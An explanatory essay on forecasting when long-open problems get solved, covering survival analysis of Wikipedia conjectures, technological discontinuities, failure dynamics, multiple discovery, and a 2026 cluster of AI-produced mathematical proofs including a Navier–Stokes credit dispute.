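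The completion criterion matters as much as the subject. CASP reports medians and averages, so AlphaFold2 could succeed even though a third of its predictions fell short of laboratory accuracy. The problem would still be unsolved if biologists had insisted on every protein in every combination. Eradication allows no exceptions, but WHO would have met its 2000 deadline for polio if the goal had been a 99% reduction. A forecaster who hears that a project is 90% done should find out whether it needs a good average or success in every case.

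New methods can also end a slow finish. Researchers made little progress on the last 8% of the genome until machines could read long stretches of DNA. Similarly, a general driving system that handled unfamiliar situations could eliminate many rare failures at once. But predicting that such a method is coming is much harder. Scientists at the ignition facility knew that a threshold existed and still misjudged by a decade when they would reach it.

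These projects are not a random sample, so counting them doesn't show how often either ending occurs. A different choice of diseases would have given a different result. The intensified campaign against smallpox took only ten years, from 1967 to the last natural case in 1977, whereas guinea worm has fallen from an estimated 3.5 million cases a year in the 1980s to fewer than 20 and has still not disappeared. Measuring how common sudden jumps are requires a sample of technologies selected without regard to how their histories ended.

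## Solution times and sudden jumps across many problems

A long list of problems, unlike a single history, can show whether researchers become more likely to solve a problem the longer it has been open. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard method in survival analysis, gives the fraction of problems still open at each age, using censoring to include the unsolved ones.

### A five-problem example

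Suppose mathematicians posed five problems at different dates, with these results so far:

| Problem | Years from posing to solution, or to today | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Solved |
| B | 20 | Still open |
| C | 30 | Solved |
| D | 60 | Solved |
| E | 100 | Still open |

The calculation stops at each age at which someone solved a problem. All five problems reached the age of ten years, and four of them stayed open beyond it. Problem B leaves the calculation at 20 years, since nobody knows what will happen to it after that. Three problems reached 30 years, and two stayed open. Two reached 60 years, and one stayed open. Multiplying these shares gives the fraction still open after 60 years:

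$$\frac{4}{5}\times\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{2} = \frac{4}{15} \approx 27\%.$$

If we ignored the open problems, we would conclude that mathematicians solve every problem of this kind within 60 years, taking 33 years on average. Counting B and E as failures would put the fraction still open after 60 years at 40%, even though B is only 20 years old.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate makes no assumption about whether the yearly chance of solution rises or falls. If the chance is constant, a simpler estimate is the number of solutions divided by the total years of observation. This gives 3 divided by 220, or 1.4% a year, for a half-life of about 51 years. Five problems are far too few to show whether a constant chance is a reasonable assumption.

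### Conjectures on Wikipedia

AI Impacts applied the method to real conjectures. In 2014 it collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, along with the dates when mathematicians proposed and resolved them, and it updated the list in 2020. The results closely fitted an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, which corresponds to a yearly chance of solution of about 0.6%. On the fitted curve, 74% of conjectures are still open after 50 years, 55% after 100 and 31% after 200.

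An exponential curve means that a problem's age carries no information about how near its solution is. If $h$ is the yearly chance, the probability that a conjecture stays open for longer than $t$ years is $e^{-ht}$. For a conjecture that has already been open for $s$ years, the probability of lasting another $t$ is

$$\frac{e^{-h(s+t)}}{e^{-hs}} = e^{-ht}.$$

The age $s$ cancels out, so with a half-life of 117 years, conjectures from 2006 and 1726 both have about a 6% chance of being solved in the next decade and an average remaining wait of 169 years. If conjectures generally became easier to solve as they aged, the fraction still open would drop faster and faster compared with the exponential curve.

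The fit is weaker evidence than it looks. AI Impacts warns that there are few data points for the longest waits, where a rising or falling rate would be easiest to see. It also left out the last point, at 750 years, because the fraction still open was zero and its spreadsheet function could not handle zeros. This omission probably matters little, because a Kaplan–Meier curve always ends at zero if the longest wait on the list ended in a solution, and the fitted curve has only about 1% of conjectures still open by then.

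Bias in the list is a more serious problem, because people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it. Suppose that 40 conjectures reach the age of 100 and that mathematicians solve ten of them, or 25%, in the following century. If Wikipedia's editors know of all ten solved conjectures but only half of the 30 open ones, the list contains ten solved and 15 open, and the share solved appears to be 40%. This bias makes the yearly chance of solving an old problem look too high, so it could hide a real fall in that chance.

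AI Impacts names two other biases. Especially hard conjectures may be more notable, which would make the estimated half-life too long for an ordinary research problem. Recently solved conjectures may also be easier to remember, although this matters only if mathematicians posed conjectures at different rates in different periods. With biases in both directions, 0.6% a year is a rough base rate for solving famous conjectures before AI could solve them. The finding that the rate doesn't change with a conjecture's age is less certain.

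### What a constant rate can hide

Even with a perfect list of problems, a constant rate of solutions across the group would not show that each problem has a constant chance of being solved. Suppose there are 100 open problems, and 97 can't be solved yet because they lack a key idea. The other three have the idea, and each has a 20% chance of being solved within the year. The group then averages 0.6 solutions a year, which is the rate AI Impacts found. That rate stays flat as long as problems gain their key idea about as often as others are solved. But the yearly chance for any single problem jumps from zero to 20% shortly before it is solved.

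Fermat's Last Theorem nearly fits this pattern. Mathematicians had no workable route to a proof for more than three centuries, and they proved it eight years after finding one. A list of solution times can't distinguish these two periods because it doesn't record what mathematicians knew at the time.

A further complication is that the solution rate for a group of problems can fall even if no problem gets harder, because the easier ones tend to be solved first. If 50 problems each have a constant 2% chance of being solved each year and another 50 have a constant 0.2% chance, the group's rate starts at 1.1% a year. After a century, about seven of the easier problems and 41 of the harder ones remain unsolved, and the group's rate has fallen to 0.45%.

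Conjectures on Wikipedia surely differ in difficulty, so one would expect their group rate to fall with age. If it really stays flat, something must be raising the chances of individual problems by enough to cancel the effect. The size of this hidden increase depends on how much the problems differ. Suppose a problem's yearly chance at age $t$ is $z\,g(t)$, where $z$ varies between problems and $g(t)$ is the same for all of them. If $z$ follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the fraction still open is

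$$\frac{1}{1+G(t)}, \qquad G(t)=\int_0^t g(u)\,du.$$

This equals $e^{-ht}$ only if $g(t) = h\,e^{ht}$, so each problem's chance of being solved must double once per half-life, or every 117 years. Growth in the number of mathematicians could easily account for such a slow rise, even if problems don't get closer to solution as they age, because far more people were working on mathematics in the old problems' later years. The forgotten open problems could also make a falling rate look flat.

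So the study is compatible with a yearly chance of solving a problem that rises sharply just before it is solved, rises slowly throughout, or doesn't rise at all. But it is evidence against the idea that forecasters can tell from a problem's age alone how close it is to being solved.

### The cluster of solutions in 2026

In 2026, researchers and AI systems resolved famous open problems faster than the base rate predicts. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

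At the AI Impacts rate of 0.6% a year, the expected number of solutions among 100 problems in six months is 0.3. The rate before 2026 in djbinder's data was reasonably close to that, at most about 0.9 solutions a year. With that average, chance alone would produce a year with four or more solutions about once in 75 years, so the old record doesn't need a special explanation, but the new figure does. If a third of the list were solved every six months, the half-life would be about eleven months instead of 117 years.

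djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The cluster would be easier to dismiss if most of the solutions were counterexamples. One counterexample is enough to disprove a general statement, so a computer that could check many candidates quickly might disprove false conjectures without being much good at proofs.

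Frequent mention indicates fame rather than difficulty, and large fields produce more mentions than small ones. AI companies have good reason to work on famous problems, so effort on this list probably rose more than effort on mathematics in general. Some of the 32 solutions may share a method or follow from one another, so they may not be independent. Ranking by mentions can also favour problems that stayed open long enough to accumulate them, which would make solutions in earlier decades look rarer. These limitations could change the comparison by a factor of several, but the rate rose at least seventyfold.

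A second list, which ranks problems differently, also shows a large jump. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, using language models to compare them in pairs. OpenAI's release of 6 October alone included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500, or 18%. Language models may share blind spots about which problems matter, and ProofAtlas says its ranking is neither an expert consensus nor a forecast of what will be solved next.

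### A new solver or nearly finished problems?

OpenAI's October release is the best evidence on what caused the cluster, because one model tried many problems at about the same time. According to the summary in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model solved or advanced 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 6% of all the problems tried, and another 27% as solutions of special cases. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts. It soon withdrew three, and another 14 needed repairs.

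At the old rate of 0.6% a year, mathematicians would solve about 24 of 4,000 problems in a year. The model fully solved about 234. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* reports that this took a matter of weeks. The comparison is rough because most of the 4,000 were probably less famous than the conjectures AI Impacts studied, and may have been easier.

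Nearness could explain such a cluster only if hundreds of problems had happened to approach their solutions at the same time. That is hard to believe, because the 372 problems came from fields as different as algebra, probability and logic, which don't normally advance together. But a new solver would affect all these fields at once.

The small effort per problem supports the same conclusion, since nobody had to spend more and more on a problem as it neared its solution. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, the model usually received a single prompt, and each solution took about three hours of computing on average. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that in August an earlier release had solved ten open problems with a total of about $2,000 worth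 of tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for).

Success rates also changed too quickly for the problems to be the cause. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts on questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In January 2026 it showed a success rate of only 1% to 2%, mostly on the easier questions. Nine months later, OpenAI's model fully solved 6% of a list that Leech and colleagues describe as major open problems. The lists differ, and the choice of problems matters a great deal. OpenAI had reported a success rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. Still, problems that had been open for decades can't have become several times easier in nine months unless someone found new tools.

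Visible progress on a problem made little difference to when it was solved. Matthew Zaremsky's group had spent four years on the Boone–Higman conjecture, a question in algebra, and Daily Maverick's *Has the kingdom of mathematics fallen?* (2026) reports that it was making about one breakthrough a year. The mathematician Tim Santens, by contrast, told Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had considered a zero-free strip for the zeta function "complete science fiction". A forecast based on recent progress would have put the two results years apart, but the release overtook the group's work and produced the first such strip on the same night.

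Nearness still helps to explain which problems the model solved. It failed to make progress on about 91% of the list, and at least some of its successes relied on methods that mathematicians had already developed. Roman Sauer, who also wrote to Proofs and Prompts, recognised a construction from his own work in the solutions to two very different problems. Leech and colleagues note that the paper on the zero-free strip describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Such problems were close to a solution in the sense that the necessary ideas existed and nobody had combined them, though few people working on the problems could tell.

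An invented example shows how both explanations can be true. Suppose 1,000 open problems each need between ten and 100,000 more expert-years of work, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. A new system that can do ten times as much work as the field could before brings another 250 of them within reach at once, even though the problems haven't changed. The new system explains why the solutions arrive together, and the amount of work left explains why these 250 problems are solved and the others aren't.

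Solving one problem can also help solve others. The October proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other results from the same release. In May 2026 OpenAI had published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, open since 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers adapted its central technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture. Some solutions in any cluster may therefore follow from others, so there may be fewer separate breakthroughs than solved problems.

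Data on which problems the model failed to solve would allow a much better test. If older problems, or problems with many solved special cases, were solved more often than the rest of the 4,000, nearness to a solution would have some predictive value even with a new solver. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has not released these data. Without them, nobody can tell whether the solved problems differ from the others in age, recent progress or anything else a forecaster could have seen.

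Recorded dates can also mislead. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes mathematician Thomas Bloom's online list of Erdős problems. Over 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, 111 of its entries changed from "open" to "solved", but mathematicians had settled some of them years earlier, and the entries changed only because someone found or checked the old proofs. The list also gained entries and readers during that time. Delayed updates and extra attention can also produce a cluster of recorded solutions, although neither could account for hundreds of new proofs in October.

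Forecasters were apparently slow to raise their estimates for other hard problems after the October release. A week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced, they still expected the problem to remain open until 2035, according to a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

### Sudden jumps in technology

AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends for discontinuities, or sudden jumps in progress (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). It calls a discontinuity large if the jump equals more than 100 years of progress on the earlier trend.

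By this measure, mathematics advanced more in six months of 2026 than it would have in 34 years at the earlier pace. That would be a moderate jump on this scale if the many separate solutions were counted as a single advance.

Grace reports ten events that clearly produced large jumps, and five more that produced clear jumps of ten to a hundred years. About 32% of the trends had at least one large and clear jump. This rate would be remarkably high if the trends were typical, but AI Impacts had gone looking for jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers listed candidates, such as the cotton gin, from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. They then chose something to measure for each, such as the cotton ginned per person per day, and favoured measures with good historical data. Discover Magazine reported that the project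 offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. The project's overview (AI Impacts, 2015) therefore describes the result as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to correct for this by using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. It classes 12 of them, or 24%, as having a big discontinuity. These are quick, subjective judgements, based mostly on each technology's Wikipedia article. If only a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, the share falls to 8%.

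The same analysis also estimates how often jumps happen. Excluding printing, it lists how long 11 technologies took to have their first big jump, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. The waits range from 13 to 163 years and average 88, which suggests a chance of about 1% a year. But that average leaves out the technologies that never had a big jump, which is the same mistake as leaving out the open problems in the five-problem example. If the other 38 had each gone 150 years without one, there would be 11 jumps in about 6,700 combined years of observation, or a chance of 0.16% a year. The analysis makes a similar correction by multiplying its 1% by the share of technologies that jump at all, which gives about 0.1%.

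Neither study can show whether jumps usually come near a goal, because most of the trends have no end-point. Progress can be very uneven even without a goal. For example, nobody had defined a final size for the Royal Navy's largest class of sailing warship, but the trend in tonnage had eleven discontinuities and the trend in displacement had six.

Research on superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, made a large jump early. In 1986 and 1987 researchers raised the record operating temperature from about 23 to 93 degrees above absolute zero. The jump came from a new class of materials, the high-temperature superconductors, and opened up a new field of research. Many hoped for a material that would work at room temperature, which was still about 200 degrees away.

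Nuclear weapons fit the idea of a jump near a goal much better. They came from a wartime project set up to build them, and Discover Magazine puts their advance over earlier explosives at about 6,000 years' worth of progress. But the jump appears where it does because of the measure chosen. Explosive power per kilogram could not reflect work on reactors, uranium separation or bomb designs until there was a bomb to explode. A chart of it in June 1945, a few weeks before the Manhattan Project's first test, would have shown none of the project's progress. The transatlantic telegraph was similar, since an unfinished cable could not carry messages across the ocean.

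## Attempts, papers and rival teams before a breakthrough

Records of failed attempts, papers, collaborations and rival teams give some evidence of what researchers were doing in the years before they succeeded, which solution dates can't provide. Most of these records measure effort, so a forecaster needs to know whether they change early enough to give warning, and how often they change when no breakthrough follows.

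### Learning from failed attempts

*Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) followed people and organisations through repeated failures in three very different activities.

| Activity | Attempts | Who made them | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, 1985–2015 | 776,721 | 139,091 researchers | Funding |
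| Start-ups with venture capital, 1970–2016 | 58,111 | 253,579 founders and other innovators | A stock-market listing or high-value sale within five years |
| Terrorist attacks, 1970–2017 | 170,350 | 3,178 organisations | At least one death |

In these records, the last failure before a success was better on average than the first (though the evidence for start-ups was weaker), so luck alone doesn't explain them. Long runs of failure were also more common than luck would produce, and they would have been rare if everyone had learned from each failure, so steady learning doesn't explain the records either.

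The model that Yin and colleagues propose lies between the two. Each attempt has many components, such as the budget and the preliminary data in a grant proposal, and each component has a quality score between 0 and 1. When people prepare a new attempt, they look back at their last $k$ attempts and find the best version of each component, with score $x^*$. They replace it with a new version of random quality with probability

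$$p = (1-x^*)^{\alpha},$$

and otherwise reuse it. New versions take time and reused ones take none. A larger $\alpha$ makes people more inclined to keep what they have.

If $k$ is zero, every attempt starts from scratch and nothing improves. If $k$ is large, people accumulate good components, so their attempts become better and quicker to prepare. The pattern changes abruptly when $k$ passes $1/\alpha$. Below that threshold, people keep experimenting with a component until its best version is too far back to reuse. Above it, they retain the best versions, and the time needed for attempt $n$ is roughly proportional to $n^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ measures how quickly people speed up.

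With $\alpha = 0.6$, for example, the threshold is 1.67. People who draw only on their last attempt never get steadily faster. For those who draw on their last two, $\gamma$ is about 0.17, and for those who draw on three or more, it is at its maximum of 0.375. At that maximum, if the formula held from the start, the tenth attempt would take 42% as long as the first.

The data show a similar split. Among people and organisations that eventually succeeded, the intervals between failures shrank roughly as the model predicts. Among those who had not succeeded and had made no attempt for at least five years, the intervals showed no significant trend. The two groups had failed about equally often, and their first attempts were equally good. But their timing already differed at the second interval, the earliest point at which it could, because the study measured every interval relative to the first.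 Quality also rose between the first and second attempts only in the group that later succeeded, although for grants this difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

The intervals shrink most at the start, not near the end. With a $\gamma$ of 0.375, the second interval is 23% shorter than the first, but the tenth is only 4% shorter than the ninth. The shrinking intervals help to identify who will succeed but are much less useful for predicting when they will.

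They don't imply a rising yearly chance of success either. Yin and colleagues found that the share of failure runs lasting at least $n$ attempts follows

$$P(N \ge n) \sim e^{-(n/\lambda)^{\beta}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the typical length of a run, and that the data are consistent with $\beta = 1-\gamma$ in all three activities. Under this formula, the chance that the next attempt succeeds falls in proportion to $n^{-\gamma}$ as failures accumulate. The time per attempt falls in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel and the chance of success per year stays constant. In the example, the tenth attempt is 42% as likely to succeed as the first but also takes 42% as long. Part of the falling chance per attempt may come from sorting, since the most capable people succeed early and leave the group.

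A simple statistical model could partly predict which grant applicants would succeed from the timing of their first three failures alone. Given one applicant who later succeeded and one who didn't, it ranked the successful one higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yin and colleagues tested the model on applicants not used to fit it, but those applicants came from the same decades, so the test was not a forecast of later years.

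A signal of this strength produces many false alarms when success is rare. If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in both groups, a rule that catches half of the future successes also flags 23% of the others. When the groups are the same size, about two-thirds of the flags are correct. For open problems with a 2% yearly chance of solution, about 4% of the flags from an equally strong signal would be correct.

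Applying the method to open problems would also require records of failed attempts, which mathematicians rarely publish. AI companies have better records because they can log every attempt their models make. Researchers could use those logs to check whether attempts on a problem start to reuse more of one another's work before the problem is solved.

### Activity in the literature

Publication records cover far more of science than records of attempts do. In *How are topics born?* (2017), the computer scientists Salatino, Osborne and Motta studied how new research topics emerge. *Early Detection of Research Trends* (2019) describes the study at greater length. New topics usually grow out of established ones, so they may show up in publications before anyone has named them, for example when papers start to combine subjects that rarely appeared together.

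Salatino, Osborne and Motta found that collaboration between "parent" topics picked up before a new topic appeared. They built a network linking topics that appear in the same papers. For each new topic, they selected the related part of the network in the years before the topic emerged, measured the pace of collaboration and the density of links there, and compared both with the same measures around established topics.

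This comparison includes only topics that are known to have emerged, and leaves out subjects that drew together and produced nothing. It therefore can't show what share of warnings would be false, which could be high even for a good signal. Suppose 100 of 10,000 small research areas will produce a new topic within a few years. A rule that catches 80 of the 100 but also flags a tenth of the other areas gives 80 correct warnings and 990 false ones. To measure the real share, researchers would have to fix their rule at some date, list every area it flagged, and wait to see what happened. The emergence of a new topic is also different from a solution, since most of the work often begins at that point.

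Changes in who works with whom are another possible signal. In *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015) studied coauthorship networks. A young field consists of many small, separate groups. When its members come to share concepts and techniques, the groups join into one that contains most of the field's researchers. They found evidence that this happens in much the same way in very different fields.

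The joining can be sudden even if collaboration grows steadily. In the simplest random network, where each author has $c$ co-authors on average, the share $S$ of authors in the largest component satisfies

$$S = 1 - e^{-cS}.$$

In a large random network where researchers average 0.9 co-authors each, the largest group of researchers linked by co-authorship contains almost none of the field. Its share rises to 18% at an average of 1.1 co-authors, 58% at 1.5 and 80% at 2. Real fields are not random networks, but the example shows why a collaboration map can change suddenly without a sudden change in the pace of research.

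Collaboration networks also seem to become denser too late to help predict the discovery that causes the change. According to the summary in *Visual Conceptualizations and Models of Science* (2009), Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur found that this happens after a period of discovery, as shared tools bring researchers together. Denser networks might still indicate that a field is now better equipped for its remaining problems, but that hypothesis would need a separate test.

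### Multiple discovery

If two teams independently reach the same result at about the same time, the problem has probably become solvable with the knowledge they share. The sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 cases of multiple discovery in 1961. Examples of multiple discovery include calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed, and natural selection, which Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both proposed. Merton argued that such cases are normal in science, because discoveries build on shared knowledge and would usually happen even without the person who gets the credit.

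Chance alone would produce some multiple discoveries, even if no problem were riper than any other. Suppose 500 solutions arrive at random among 1,000 problems. About 607 problems get no solution, 303 get one and 90 get two or more. Nearly a quarter of the solved problems are then multiple discoveries, although every problem was equally likely to be solved throughout. Researchers therefore can't tell from a list of multiple discoveries whether some problems are riper than others unless they compare it with the number of discoveries that only one person made.

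Close timing is harder to attribute to chance. If a rival has a 10% chance of solving a problem in a given year, the chance that it does so in one particular month is less than 1%. Ripeness could explain the timing, but so could a new tool reaching both teams, one team hearing about the other's work, or a team with a finished result hurrying to publish it.

Rival teams' partial results are more useful to a forecaster than a double solution, because they can appear before the problem is solved. In 1936 Bartel van der Waerden made a conjecture about how often the solutions of a polynomial equation fail to be interchangeable in the way that the square root of 5 and its negative are. Quanta Magazine's *New Proof Illuminates the Hidden Structure of Common Equations* (2022) describes decades of slow, steady progress on the conjecture that had recently sped up. On 28 June 2021 Sam Chow and Rainer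 Dietmann posted a paper with significant new results. A team of six posted another the following week, and on 1 July Manjul Bhargava presented a proof of a slightly modified version of the conjecture. Two weeks later he presented one of the full conjecture.

An observer who noticed the cluster would have had less than three weeks' warning. A cluster can also be a false signal. A burst of work on gaps between primes in 2013 brought in several teams, including two researchers who independently found the same method, but nobody proved the twin prime conjecture in the following ten years.

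### Scooping in structural biology

Simultaneous work is unusually easy to count in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank before publishing it, and the bank keeps it hidden until publication, usually for two to six months. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams had uploaded the same structure before any of them could see a rival's version. These races involved 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%.

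Every project in the data succeeded, so the methods of the time were good enough for each of these structures. Yet about 95% of the projects had no rival this close to publication. A lack of simultaneous solutions is therefore weak evidence that existing methods can't solve a problem. The 5% figure for projects with such a rival excludes races that ended earlier, either because one team published before its rival had uploaded anything or because the rival gave up.

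Teams were more likely to compete over protein structures that were expected to attract more citations. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein used facts known before a project began to predict how many citations its structure would receive. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were four percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th, and teams finished them more than two months sooner. But their measured quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

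Competition therefore seems to help teams finish sooner partly by lowering the standard of their work, as it did when the Human Genome Project brought forward its rough draft. Promising structures might also be lower in quality because they are harder to solve, so Hill and Stein checked this in several ways. The link between promise and low quality was weaker among publicly funded groups that had less reason to publish first. In a survey experiment that varied how competitive a project appeared, researchers in several fields said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks on a competitive project.

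The teams were reacting more to a general fear of rivals than to any particular rival. Most of the losing teams learned of their competitor only near the end. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 researchers, who on average estimated a 27% chance of being scooped between submission and publication, but the recorded rate was 3%. The researchers also expected a scooped paper to get 59% fewer citations than the winner, but the actual loss was 21%. A field may contain few real races even when everyone in it feels that a rival is about to finish, and models in which firms adjust their effort to a rival's visible position don't describe such a field well.

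### The Navier–Stokes race

In September 2026 OpenAI started work on several famous problems after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. One of the seven concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The question is whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. According to Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*, the institute's rules allow an answer in which a smooth outside force pushes the fluid.

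Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on such questions with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) gives dates from both sides:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain key results on two related sets of equations, Euler and Boussinesq |
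| 22 August | Their first AI-generated proof passes a computer check |
| 1 September | OpenAI starts work after hearing that someone has solved two Millennium problems |
| 3 September | Buckmaster contacts an OpenAI mathematician after learning that news of his progress has reached the company |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents prove that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down under a smooth force |
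| 6 September | Buckmaster and OpenAI researchers talk |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces its result, hours after Buckmaster publishes his |

Both efforts sped up towards the end. Buckmaster said that he and Alpöge progressed slowly for nearly a year, then much faster from mid-August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. They were using several AI models from both companies, so better tools may explain the change as well as being closer to a solution does.

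OpenAI's effort depended more directly on how close it thought it was to a solution. Some of its agents started with the Euler equations, which leave out friction. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that they found a breakdown after roughly 50 hours, which convinced OpenAI that Navier–Stokes was within reach. The company then turned to that harder problem and had a proof 38 hours later. The whole effort used about 10,000 agents, and OpenAI estimated that a customer would have paid $15 million for something similar. That is about 75,000 times the average cost of solving each of the ten open problems that an earlier OpenAI release had solved in August.

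Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. OpenAI proved that the Euler equations can break down without any force, and then that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with one. Hindustan Times reports that on 7 September the mathematician Terence Tao thought Buckmaster and Alpöge's work fell short of the Millennium problem but that finishing it looked feasible. OpenAI's agents had finished a proof two days earlier, but the company had not yet announced it.

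A bitter dispute arose over how OpenAI's effort began. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem because it had heard about his work. He also alleges that the company pressed him to accept publication arrangements he didn't want, and twice proposed leaving Alpöge out as an author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. He asked whether OpenAI's model had seen drafts that he and Alpöge had stored in Codex, the company's programming tool, and says he got no clear answer about whether it had trained on them.

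OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted the effort, and later traced the rumour to Buckmaster and Alpöge. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that the company denies any ties to their research. OpenAI also says it did not access their user data. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher whom Buckmaster named, called the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI says it recognised the pair's priority for their earlier result and offered to release the two results together. The two sides describe their private conversations differently. On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners signed a declaration warning that competition among AI companies could damage mathematics.

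Whoever is right about credit, these were not independent discoveries in Merton's sense, because OpenAI would not have started when it did without the rumour. The rumour was that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved two Millennium problems, when they had actually solved related problems. Because of it, a company with enormous computing resources still decided that an attempt was worthwhile. News of progress can therefore raise the yearly chance of a solution by attracting effort, even if it exaggerates how near the solution is. Forecasters outside the two groups would have had little chance to use the rumour, because OpenAI announced its result only a week after starting work.

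### Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP on one day

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s, the closest coincidence of that year. The conjecture concerns the permanent and the determinant, two numbers calculated from a square grid of numbers. Each is a sum of products that take one entry from each row and column, but in the determinant half of the products have a minus sign. Those signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find the determinant of an $n$-by-$n$ grid with a number of additions and multiplications that grows like a fixed power of $n$. Valiant conjectured that no such method exists for the permanent. Computer scientists write this as VP ≠ VNP and had long seen it as an easier problem to try before the more famous P ≠ NP.

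Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the two results. Anthropic proved that the permanent requires at least $e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ operations for some constant $c$, and OpenAI proved the same with an exponent of 5/4 in place of 4/3. Anthropic's expression equals

$$n^{\,c(\log n)^{1/3}},$$

so the power of $n$ itself keeps growing, and no fixed power is enough. It grows very slowly. With $c = 1$, it is about 2.4 when $n$ is a million, while the best known methods take roughly $2^n$ operations. This is another problem where the measured gap and the open question are separate matters, because the proofs settle Valiant's conjecture and leave nearly all of the distance between the two bounds in place.

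Xataka's *La IA ha encontrado nuevas pistas para uno de los grandes problemas* reports that the two releases came six hours apart. Aaronson thinks the methods look similar. Both compress a calculation and then use diagonalisation, a classic technique that constructs an object to differ from every item on a list. That similarity fits Merton's argument, since it suggests the necessary ideas were already available to anyone able to combine them. OpenAI's bound is weaker, which is a modest reason to think OpenAI didn't simply rework Anthropic's paper.

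It was also the second such coincidence in about a month. In October both companies had announced on the same day that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. The hypothesis is, roughly, that computers can solve certain problems only by trying nearly every possible answer.

Chance alone is a poor explanation for two same-day results. Suppose each company had an independent 50% chance of solving each of 100 famous problems within a year, with dates spread evenly over the year. The companies would have about 25 solved problems in common, and the expected number solved by both on the same day would be only 0.07. But results released on the same day could have been discovered weeks apart. A company with a finished proof may hold it back while it checks and writes up the result, then publish within hours of a rival's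 announcement.

The coincidences could also arise if two companies with similarly capable models were trying the same list of famous problems. If so, an announcement by one company is evidence of what the other can do, including on problems where neither has made visible progress. To distinguish this explanation from the ripeness of particular problems, the companies would have to publish the dates of their failed attempts as well as their successes. If both had repeatedly failed to prove VP ≠ VNP with earlier models and then succeeded with new ones, better models would be the likelier cause, whereas a new technique would be the likelier cause if the same models had failed until it appeared in the literature.

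## Researchers' own judgements of how near a solution is

People who work on a problem know things that don't appear in publication records, such as which approaches failed last month and which one looks promising now. If they could tell when a solution is near, a forecaster could ask them. Psychologists have tested this ability on short puzzles, and AI researchers have estimated in surveys how far their fields have come. Mathematicians have made many guesses about famous problems, and some of those guesses can now be checked.

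### Feelings of closeness

Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, asked people to rate how close they felt to a solution while they worked on problems. In the first experiment, 26 volunteers tried ten problems each. Five were multi-step problems, such as measuring out exactly 77 ounces of water with four containers of other sizes, and five were insight problems, which seem to depend on a single idea. One insight problem asked on which day water lilies will cover half a lake if their area doubles every day and they cover the whole lake on day 60. (The answer is day 59.) Every 15 seconds, the volunteers marked how close they felt on a line from "cold" to "hot".

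The second experiment used 73 students and replaced the multi-step problems with school algebra. A person's ratings were usable only if they had solved at least one problem of each type and had not done so immediately. This left 19 people in the first experiment and 39 in the second.

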